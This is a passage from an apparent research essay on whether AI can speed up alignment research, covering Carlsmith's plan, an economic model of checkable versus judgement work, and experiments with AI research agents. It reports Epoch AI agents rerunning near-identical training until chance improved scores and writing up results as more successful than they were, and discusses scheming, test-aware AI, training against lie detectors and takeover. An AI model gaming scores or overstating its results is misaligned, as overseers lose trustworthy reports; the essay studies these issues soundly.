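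The commenter replied that people can check the insights an AI offers but can't see the ones it misses. When an AI names a key idea that a paper lacks, a reader can usually confirm the omission, but the reader learns very little if the AI reports that the paper looks fine. The commenter had already seen language models miss serious confusions in this way. Another participant proposed two less demanding standards, that an AI should raise the considerations it knows about and that it shouldn't be much worse than human researchers at raising important ones.

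Carlsmith answered that, unless the AI is scheming, the same difficulty arises when a company asks it for a better neural network design. The company can test each design it gets but doesn't know which designs the AI failed to think of. The commenter roughly agreed, and expected market pressure to improve AI's conceptual thinking because ordinary science needs it. That makes the problem less specific to alignment, but missing an objection to a safety argument could lead a company to release a dangerous system, while missing a better design loses it some efficiency.

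Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that capabilities research and other sciences face evaluation problems too, since companies will then spend heavily on solving them. Another commenter argued that companies could avoid these problems instead of solving them. Suppose an investor gives an AI $100,000 and promises to press a reward button if the AI turns it into $1 billion. The investor waits a year before pressing it, to check for lawbreaking and other tricks. The investor only needs to see the outcome, not understand the AI's reasoning. The commenter thought much of the economy could run this way, but alignment couldn't, because nobody could withhold the reward after an AI takeover.

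Carlsmith had anticipated part of this in his essay, noting that such rewards arrive too slowly to be good training signals. The commenter responded that people reached the moon without practising on earlier moon landings. If an AI can pursue long projects as flexibly as people do, companies may have less reason to learn how to evaluate its reasoning than Carlsmith hopes.

Carlsmith conceded the most on the claim that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate. He thought this "very possible" and was very worried that the least cautious developers would push ahead too early. He proposed restraint on capabilities, probably supported by norms and laws, so his plan depends partly on politics.

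### Whether experiments can be enough

Some theorists think that no amount of experimentation could align a superintelligence, because the most important test, whether it would take over the world when it really could, is too dangerous to run. Carlsmith agrees that this test is too dangerous, but replies in an appendix that people often predict behaviour they haven't observed. For example, someone who knows Bob well can be confident, before handing him a butcher's knife, that he won't stab anyone. The analogy is weaker if a superintelligence can recognise tests and behave differently in them. Carlsmith calls this a crucial issue that experiments could still help with.

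Another argument is that more capable systems have new problems, so studying weaker ones isn't enough. Carlsmith responds by proposing to study the stronger system too, if people can prevent it from taking over while they do. He thinks a superintelligence that people only scan would be easier to contain than one they put to work.

Critics also argue, in a version of Goodhart's law, that developers who keep changing a model until their lie detector stops reporting lies only teach the model to lie undetectably. Carlsmith accepts the danger but thinks it depends on how developers use the detector. Training directly against the detector puts far more pressure on it than using it as a final check.

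The broadest argument is that a superintelligence, like a rocket, is safe only if its builders understand it extremely well. Carlsmith accepts that this will take a lot of theory, but notes that engineers learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors mostly with theories they could test. This is a good reply to the claim that experiments can't produce deep understanding. However, rocket engineers could learn from launches that exploded, and alignment researchers can't count on surviving a comparable failure.

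### Time for the second step

Carlsmith says he has no "fancy" answer to the practical problems. People have to supply the staff, money and computing power, and make the time. Even with an alignment MVP, he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rush through the remaining research while AI capabilities were growing explosively.

Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, estimates in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nothing slows AI down. He expects better grading of AI work to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AIs will find the solution while AI capabilities are growing rapidly. On his estimate,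 if the empirical work comes first and takes a year, there is a one-in-three chance that the conceptual work will start too late.

A slowdown would improve those odds, and some company leaders now discuss one openly. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published a second essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", which sets out what AI legislation should include.

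Time won't be enough unless somebody decides to begin the second step. The drunk in the earlier example could work out when to leave the lamp, but research managers have no such clear signal because there is always another measurable failure to reduce. Carlsmith doesn't specify when they should switch, though he does worry that talk of leaving alignment to AI could make people complacent about how much they still have to do.

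The two steps can overlap, however, so outsiders can look for signs that a company is following the plan. It should already be using some of its AI labour for experiments like the one with string theory, while it still has many measurable failures to fix. If nearly all of that labour goes into improving scores on known failures, the company can't use the second step to justify its choice of work.

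## The case that cheap execution makes human judgement more valuable

Carlsmith would hand conceptual work to AI once people can check it. Other researchers think that cheap AI labour should lead people to spend more of their time on hard-to-check work straight away. They reason that if anyone can get an experiment run cheaply, the scarce skill is knowing which experiments are worth running.

David Africa, in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), makes this case for a team that both does alignment research and funds it. He thinks five properties decide how soon AI takes over a research task: how cheaply someone can verify the output, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields the task draws on. These properties tend to go together, which gives him four categories of work:

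- **A, specified execution:** running a set of benchmarks on a new model, or proving a lemma when the proof strategy is clear.
- **B, open-ended technical work within a field:** finding a new proof strategy, or designing a new test for sycophancy.
- **C, formalisation:** turning a vague worry into a precise question. For example, someone has to define "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well to hide other aims, precisely enough to write a test and be confident that it tests the right thing.
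- **D, strategic judgement:** deciding what the field should work on, or how far to trust a model when the evidence is mixed.

Most work in categories C and D is hard to check, unlike work in category A. Africa thinks most of his team's research agendas are still in category C, since three of the five lack the right precise questions. An AI can suggest twenty ways to formalise a worry, but he thinks a person still has to judge which one captures it. He expects AI to make this work perhaps twice as productive, with no sudden jump within 18 months.

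Five agendas known to one team are a small sample, and he calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation "thin". He also mentions Google DeepMind's research on debate, which is in category B. It went slowly despite a strong team with access to automation, because the researchers kept running into problems that were hard to anticipate, such as juries whose verdicts were too correlated.

He concludes from these categories that his own team should concentrate on C and D and build tools to do A. He thinks grantmakers should fund B and C and stop funding A, because AI will soon implement known methods very cheaply. He would fund researchers with good taste and tools that let each of them direct more AI labour, though he is unsure about hiring large numbers of such researchers.

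### What has happened since March

Africa forecast that AI would do nearly all of category A at some point between September 2026 and March 2027. That hadn't happened by the start of that period, at least at Anthropic, where none of the work rated in July was fully autonomous.

He also guessed that mathematics and theoretical computer science would be automated 6 to 12 months after empirical machine learning, so theory grants would need human researchers for longer. Later results have made that guess out of date. When he wrote, the best model solved 37.5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In October, a Claude model working without human input found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a famous logic problem, according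 to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

Finding a new algorithm is category B work, which he had told grantmakers to keep funding. In theory, the case for paying people now rests mainly on category C. Mathematicians stated the logic problem precisely decades ago, but nobody has yet stated most alignment problems precisely. He forecasts no sudden jump in formalisation before September 2027, and early tests of AI research judgement haven't shown such a jump.

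### A small model of the split

An invented model can show when cheap execution should push people towards judgement. Suppose that progress depends on hours of checkable work, C, and hours of hard-to-check work, H, with equal weights. AI multiplies what an hour of checkable work produces by a:

progress = [(aC)^((σ−1)/σ) + H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. If σ is above 1, plenty of one can largely replace the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer kind limits output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks in the second case "weak links", because even an unlimited supply of all the others can't lift output above that of the scarcest one. At σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to 1 ÷ (1/(aC) + 1/H), so progress can't exceed H, however productive the experiments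 become.

For a fixed number of hours, the best ratio of checkable work (C) to judgement (H) is a^(σ−1). Suppose there are 100 hours and σ is 0.5. Before AI, when a is 1, the best split is even and yields 25 units of progress. If AI makes checkable work ten times as productive and nobody reallocates their hours, progress rises to 45. Moving 26 of the 50 checkable hours to judgement raises it to 58. If σ is 2, people should instead put 91% of their hours into checkable work, because the additional experiments can replace most of the thinking.

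Now suppose that funders count hard-to-check work at only a fraction v of its worth. They will choose a ratio of a^(σ−1) × v^(−σ). With v = 0.1 and a = 10, the share of hours going to checkable work is:

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best share before AI | 50% | 50% |
| Best share after AI | 24% | 91% |
| Funders' share before AI | 76% | 99% |
| Funders' share after AI | 50% | 99.9% |

At σ = 0.5, even these biased funders respond to AI by moving people towards judgement. Checkable work falls from 76% of hours to 50%, but that is still about twice the best share, and the field makes 21% less progress than it could. At σ = 2, a field with unbiased funders moves from 50% to 91% checkable work, which is the best share. The direction in which AI moves a field therefore doesn't show whether its alignment portfolio is wrong. Someone who measured only that direction would miss the misallocation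 in the first field and wrongly suspect one in the second.

This complicates the streetlight worry. Part of that worry is that progress on checkable questions doesn't answer the neglected ones, which means that σ is low. But if σ is low, a sensible manager should move people away from experiments as they become faster to run. If effort still shifts toward the faster work, something must be distorting the choice, such as the selection of easy problems that Wentworth describes or badly designed rewards.

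Counting papers would also mislead us about how people spend their time. At the best split after AI, they spend 76 hours on judgement and 24 on checkable work, but those 24 hours produce as much as 240 did before. Checkable work goes from half of the output to about three quarters, even though people have shifted their time towards judgement.

The factor of ten is a generous assumption. If AI only doubles what an hour of checkable work produces, the best share of hours to spend on that work at σ = 0.5 falls from 50% to 41%, a change a research manager would hardly notice. The model also leaves out computing power, which matters a great deal for experiments and less for argument.

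### Why rewards favour measured work

Funders don't have to think the hard questions unimportant for v to be small. It is enough that they reward what they can measure.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom begin *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching what the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and so preferred a fixed salary.

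In the economists' model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and a bonus affects how the worker divides it as well as how hard he or she works. If an employer can't measure one of the tasks, the only way to encourage it through pay is to reward the other one less. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for each unit of measured work is:

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

Here B₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and d is how much unmeasured work the worker drops to do one more unit of measured work. Suppose an extra test point is worth 1, an extra unit of creative teaching is worth 2, and each extra test point displaces half a unit of creative teaching. The best bonus is then zero, even though test scores are valuable and easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best when the job is worthless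 without the unmeasured task and the worker can shift effort freely between the two tasks. They assume that people will do some work without a bonus, which is surely true of most researchers.

A grant renewed for published results creates much the same distortion as the teachers' bonus, and AI makes it worse. If an hour of checkable work used to yield one result and now yields ten, it also earns ten times the credit. A funder who pays by the result would have to cut the credit for each one to a tenth to keep the old balance. The model above held v fixed at 0.1, which may be too optimistic if funders expect more results as they become easier to produce.

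One remedy is to put the measured and unmeasured tasks into separate jobs, with strong incentives only in the first. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should make the two jobs differ as much as possible in how easily their tasks can be measured, even when the workers are identical. Africa's plan for his own team is similar, with AI doing the measured job and people doing the other. But this works only if the tasks can be separated, and in research they may not be. A scientist who never looks at raw results may get worse at choosing what to test.

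### Estimates of substitution in research

No economist seems to have estimated σ for the two kinds of alignment work, but several have estimated or assumed it for neighbouring cases.

The most relevant estimate of σ is about 0.5. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) takes it from an earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which analysed hundreds of scientific and technological fields separately. They estimated an exponent, θ, that was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. Since σ = 1/(1 − θ), a θ of −1 gives a σ of 0.5, the value in the example above. But the estimate comes from variation in the people working on research, with no AI involved, so it probably reflects how far a strong colleague makes up for a weak one more than how far experiments make up for judgement.

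Benjamin Jones also points out that his computer can invert a matrix in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. Charles Jones (2026) uses the same example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* and adds that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets σ between the tasks of AI research at 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. In the small model, 0.61 would put the best share of checkable work after AI at 29%, and the range would put it between 9% and 40%, which is still below half. However, Tadepalli took the 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy. Other models of growth through AI use 0.5 to 0.67, but they rely on estimates of how machines replace workers in general, so their agreement adds little support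 for 0.61 in AI research.

Estimates of σ inside AI companies can change greatly depending on how computing power is measured. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour and computing power replace each other. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, so the two were good substitutes. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. They had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

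The same difficulty would arise in alignment, although their inputs aren't C and H. The answer would depend on what counts as a unit of checkable work. If any experiment counts, there will soon be plenty. If the experiment has to be on a model as capable as the ones people worry about, computing power may run short before judgement does.

A value below 1 is still the better guess for alignment, because running more experiments doesn't make up for a badly posed question, and a good question about how models behave still needs an experiment to answer it. Carlsmith's plan gives the best reason to guess higher, since some of his experiments are meant to improve the methods people use to judge arguments. If they succeed, checkable work would replace some of the work that is hard to check.

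### Whether judgement stays human

The case depends on AI speeding up execution much more than judgement. If AI also multiplies hard-to-check work, by a factor b, the best ratio becomes (a/b)^(σ−1). If b is 2, which is Africa's guess for formalisation, then with a = 10 and σ = 0.5 the best share of checkable work is 31%, compared with 24% when b = 1. If b rises to equal a, the best share returns to 50% and there is no longer a reason to move people to hard-to-check work.

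In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) think this is already under way. They criticise economic models that assume AI will always need human judgement, because AI agents that plan and learn are increasingly acquiring that judgement themselves. In their account, people's capacity to verify what agents have done stays scarce. They expect AI to lower the value of any work that someone can measure, however difficult or prestigious, and they advise investors to fund what nobody can measure yet. For alignment, this leads to much the same advice as Africa's for different reasons, although people would spend more of their time checking work and less choosing questions.

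There is also a strong incentive to automate the tasks that hold back the rest. Benjamin Jones calculates how much faster progress would be if AI became infinitely good at its share of research, using σ = 0.5 and assuming that machines start with a third of research spending. Progress would be only 2.25 times as fast if people kept all their present tasks, but 4 times as fast if AI also took over a quarter of those tasks, and 225 times as fast if it took over 90%. Jones and Tonetti similarly estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, though the estimate relies on ChatGPT to date each task's automation.

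METR measures the length of the tasks that an AI completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. It has found that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli's rough estimate is that each doubling automates about 60% of the AI research that still needs people. At that pace, three doublings, or about 13 months, would leave people with only 7% of the AI research they do today.

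I would not rely on this for judgement, because the calculation ranks tasks by how long they take. It uses 96 tasks that METR could time people doing, and most of them are clearly defined. An expert might need only ten minutes to decide whether a definition of deception captures the right concern, but a model that can do a week of programming might still fail at it.

Africa still takes seriously the possibility that taste is an intuitive shortcut to answers that a machine could find by searching. New ways of checking alignment claims, such as tools that quickly turn a formal definition into predictions, would also make category C more like category B. Category D might matter less than Africa supposes. If Carlsmith is right that independent lines of evidence can support a safety case, people may only need to weigh a lot of B and C work. But D is essential if aligning a superintelligence takes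 an argument that no human can follow.

People may also keep the job of judging for a while and then lose the ability to do it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, model a world with AI "geniuses" in which the best human researchers at first move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge. Those researchers need training, but Catalini and colleagues warn of a "missing junior loop", in which companies automate the entry-level work that used to turn beginners into experts. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, similarly suggest that scientists who leave problem-solving to AI may lose the expertise they need to find problems.

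The most serious difficulty with the advice to stop funding category A is that junior alignment researchers have mostly learned by running experiments. A funder who stops paying for that work may save money now but have fewer researchers with good judgement in five years. If AI has good judgement by then, the loss won't matter much. Otherwise, the field will be short of the people it needs most under this argument.

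## Which alignment tasks AI speeds up

Researchers have begun to test how far AI's research judgement lags behind its skill at running experiments. This work is relevant to the first claim in the chain, that AI speeds up checkable alignment work more than hard-to-check work. The clearest successes come from two Anthropic projects in which AI agents invented training methods and a computer scored each method.

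### Training a strong model with a weak one

In spring 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents study how to train a strong model when its only supervisor is a weaker one (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). They scored each method by the performance gap recovered, where 1 means the strong model does as well as it could with perfect training. According to the technology site The Decoder, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each had a workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, and they shared a forum and a server that scored their methods.

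Two human researchers had spent seven days on four of the most promising methods from earlier work and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Anthropic reports that the agents reached 0.97 after five more days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, including model training. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its next study, their work would have cost about $17,000. The agents therefore recovered about four times as much of the gap for a similar total cost.

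The models were small. The strong one had about 4 billion parameters, and its supervisor had half a billion. The news site gentic.news reports that Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the winning method on its production model, Claude Sonnet. That doesn't rule out a small gain, but the method may have suited only the models and data the agents used to develop it. The agents clearly sped up the search for a higher score, but it is much less clear that they sped up research on supervising stronger AI, which the score was meant to represent.

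### Ten failures that benchmarks measure

Anthropic's larger study, by Chen and colleagues, was better protected against this problem. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents could read one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

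Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(trained model's score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. A method that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of about 0.42. If any benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

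The best method for each failure achieved between 26% and 96% of the possible improvement. The lowest figure was for sycophancy and the highest was for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a proxy for its goal instead of doing what the user wants. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, their methods didn't generalise. People had to supply several different measures of the same failure before a higher score was good evidence of a safer model.

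Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model use, excluding GPUs, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, while eight hours of a researcher's time would cost $1,200.

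This comparison favors the agents. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. The human results were also easy to beat on three of the seven failures, where no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the capability check. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

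Starting from a researcher's idea made little difference either. Thirty runs that did so scored about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. All the agents had read the same literature, and they could abandon the researcher's idea if something else worked better. The result suggests that an experienced researcher's opening idea adds little once someone has set the target, but it doesn't show whether agents can choose the target.

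The agents also stayed close to published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed the same approach from an earlier paper. That was enough to make progress, and it is a low-effort way to find out how much known methods can achieve.

An early test on a production model went better than the spring test. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the 65% comes from the same kind of automated audit that the agent was trying to improve on.

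### Judging research proposals

Choosing which project to pursue is harder to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often models prefer the same safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for empirical projects. Ten safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points above the other.

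Other researchers shared that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than guessing. Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill, because if all 19 models had guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one scored that high. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and it improved similarly when it rated proposals one at a time, a pattern that is harder to explain by luck.

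The 77% agreement among researchers describes the cases that people found clearest. Before the discussions, and without any filter for confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Noise in their opinions lowers the human score as well as the models' scores, and can make the gap between them look smaller than it is. If one proposal in each pair really is better and researchers make independent mistakes, 77% agreement means that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, and a model that matches them 60% of the time is right about 64% of the time. The true gap would then be 23 points instead of 17.

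This calculation is unreliable if researchers make the same mistakes, because a model could then lose marks for being right. Shared fashions in research would lead them to make the same mistakes.

Some of the gap may be easy to close. Models tended to favour the proposal that best answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. That gain amounts to only about three pairs, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

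### Carrying out a whole project

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, which is close to alignment. The other was about how models that work with tables can detect unfamiliar data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for GPUs. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

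Each reviewer rejected the paper they read, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Africa, who had already forecast slow progress in this kind of judgement, reviewed the persona paper and called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow.

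The agents did all the engineering without help, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected. Their first hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors. But the agents made poor decisions about what to do with early results. They dropped ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and the persona agent settled on a method after 5 hours although it had planned to explore for 42. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the design.

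Two projects can't establish a success rate. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approaches to the same questions. But the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, so those faults were also visible to reviewers without a rival paper. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

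These were empirical questions, so other scientists could test the final claims. During the six days, though, the agents had no score they could use to judge whether an idea was worth a better experiment. Much of normal science has this problem, including alignment research that is clearly not philosophical.

Models have improved since those runs, but they still have difficulty with less structured work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

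### When a clear score isn't enough

Epoch AI also ran a test in which the agents did have a clear score. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared their techniques with a recent human method, unknown to either model, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for the slowdown, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look more successful and original than they were. Newer models did better but still couldn't match the human method, even though they had probably seen the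 paper on it in training.

Epoch's comparison puts AI at a disadvantage, while Chen's favors it. Epoch compared a single project by each model with a published method that had worked, out of many that researchers tried and abandoned. Chen and colleagues compared the best of about 150 AI methods with a handful of human ideas. The difference in AI's ability between the two tasks is therefore probably smaller than the results suggest.

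Both groups of agents had a number to improve, so that alone can't explain the difference in their results. Chen's agents started with models that nobody had trained against the failure in question, so published methods could bring large gains, while Epoch's agents had to beat a strong method that people had already refined. Chen's agents could also test an idea in half an hour. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's description of agents as exceptionally strong on "hill-climbable" problems. These are problems where progress is easy to verify and people or agents can try many approaches with little effort.

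AI seems to speed up checkable work only where trials need few resources and known methods can still improve results. The share of work that fits this description may shrink. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when models work on something for days, so researchers will need many long runs to observe them. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

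### Whether the gap is in ability or in measurement

AI does much better at some kinds of judgement than TASTE suggests. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives a model a fixed research problem and measures how well it designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate agent writes the code, so the model's programming skill doesn't affect the score. A taste score of 2 means the model matched the best human expert with half the computing power. On eight tasks in AI research and development, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the human cost per attempt. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

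Designing an experiment takes judgement, but in that test someone else has chosen the problem and how to score it. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Other evidence fits this division less neatly. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the field's broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. This kind of test rewards predicting what researchers will do, so a good idea that nobody pursued would earn no credit.

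Models are also improving at judging arguments. Cooper and colleagues built three benchmarks for reasoning about questions that experiments can't readily settle. In the most heavily weighted one, models rate 1,461 arguments against various positions, and the researchers compare these ratings with an expert's. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.6 in August 2026 on an index where 0 means guessing and the practical ceiling is about 91. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. On multiple-choice questions about decision theory, Fable 5 got 98% right.

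One person supplied nearly all the ratings of arguments, but when other experts rated the same arguments, the experts agreed with each other much more than models agreed with them. This makes the scores easier to trust than those from TASTE. The task is also narrower, since a reader can often see that an objection doesn't address the argument it is meant to rebut without knowing which of two research projects the field would learn more from.

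Measurement therefore accounts for part of the gap. TASTE can't distinguish a model with bad judgement from one that disagrees with researchers for good reasons. But the failures in the study by Kirgis and colleagues are harder to attribute to measurement, because the agents ignored explicit instructions and criticisms they had already received. Current agents seem to lack some of the ability that open-ended research requires.

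Even so, these experiments mostly test what AI can do alone, while the first claim is about how much AI speeds up research. Someone working on a conceptual question might work much faster with an AI that finds objections, even if the AI would choose a poor question on its own. A model could also be excellent at experiments but save little time if people had to check every result.

### What a proof checker adds

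AI's recent results in mathematics suggest that software could also check some alignment theory. Suppose a theorist wants to know whether a judge of limited ability can reach the right answer by listening to two stronger AIs debate. Once the theorist states the question precisely, an AI can search for a proof and a proof checker can confirm it with little effort. Previously, other theorists would have had to read the proof line by line.

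A proof checker confirms only that a theorem's conclusion follows from its assumptions. For a theorem about AI debate, it can't confirm that real models would debate the way the theorem requires, or that the definition of a right answer fits the questions people care about. An AI could prove many theorems about a definition of honesty that leaves out the most dangerous kind of deception.

Faster proofs might still help people choose definitions. If an AI can quickly prove that a proposed definition has an absurd consequence, the theorist can discard it after an afternoon instead of a year. But someone has to recognise that the consequence is absurd. Some other questions can't be handled this way at all. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), which argues for more numerical safety tasks, gives the example of whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

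### An experiment that would settle it

The most direct test would compare how fast people work with and without AI. Researchers could take checkable and hard-to-check alignment projects, randomly allow AI on half of each kind, and have several graders judge the results without knowing which teams used AI. The time saved at equal quality would give the multipliers for AI's effect, a for checkable work and b for hard-to-check work, which were assumed in the small model of the split. The first claim is true if a is larger than b.

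The graders would be the weak point, because if experts agree only 53% of the time about hard-to-check work, their grades would be a poor measure of its quality. Projects that take months instead of years could be judged better by carrying them out. Models and researchers could each predict which of two proposals will prove more useful, other teams could complete both, and graders could compare the finished work. The models' low scores on TASTE would reflect mostly the test if they predicted these outcomes as well as researchers did, and a gap in ability if they predicted them worse.

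Such a study would need roughly 110 pairs of projects to reliably distinguish judges who are right 60% of the time from judges who are right 77% of the time, and about 600 pairs if the weaker judges were right 70% of the time. AI makes it easier to run that many experiments, though graders would still have to read the results. The study would not help with proposals for controlling a superhuman system, because nobody can observe how they turn out until such a system exists.

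## Earlier fields whose research followed what could be measured

The second claim in the chain is that effort moves towards whatever AI has made fast. AI agents have worked on alignment for too short a time to settle this. But in other fields, some questions have long been much easier to measure than others, and there is good evidence on how researchers responded in genetics, economics and machine learning. These three fields aren't a random sample, since people mostly write about fields that went strikingly wrong or right.

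### Genes that few people study

Humans have more than 19,000 protein-coding genes. The Human Genome Project finished mapping them in 2003, but biologists still concentrate on a small fraction. According to *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* (2014), more than a third of these genes had almost no literature or known function.

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues tested how much of this pattern a gene's own properties could explain. They trained a statistical model to predict how many papers a gene had received from 430 of its features, such as its length, how much of its protein a common type of laboratory cell contains, and how well people tolerate mutations in it. On genes left out of the training, the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the real one, where 1 would be a perfect match. Using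 just 15 of the features gave a correlation of 0.61. Biologists had already suspected that all 15 affected how easily a gene could be studied with traditional methods.

Adding the number of papers on the matching genes in mice, flies and other laboratory organisms raised the correlation to 0.87. Early attention also lasted, since the 16% of all genes reported by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

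The convenient genes are also, to some extent, the important ones. The most studied genes are about three to five times as likely as others to be genes that people can't easily do without, or that large genetic surveys have linked to a trait. Yet they get about 13 times as much attention as the least studied. That gap doesn't prove that biologists have their priorities wrong, because the best way to divide research among genes depends on how quickly extra papers lose value. Suppose one gene is four times as important as another. It should get four times as many papers if the value of research on a gene grows with the logarithm of the number of papers, and 16 times as many if the value grows with the square root.

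Funding gives stronger evidence. A gene's properties, together with the dates when biologists first reported its counterparts in other organisms, predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health spent on it with a correlation of 0.70. Known links to diseases predicted spending with a correlation of only 0.43, and adding them to the other information raised the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.73. Even 0.43 may overstate the influence of disease, because biologists find disease links by studying genes, so they find more of them for popular genes. However, some of the 15 features, such as how badly mutations harm people, reflect importance as well as convenience, so no single correlation can separate the influence of the two.

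The gene C1orf106 is an example of this neglect. It has the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a chronic bowel disease, and often turns up in experiments on gene activity, but nobody followed it up until shortly before Stoeger and colleagues wrote their paper.

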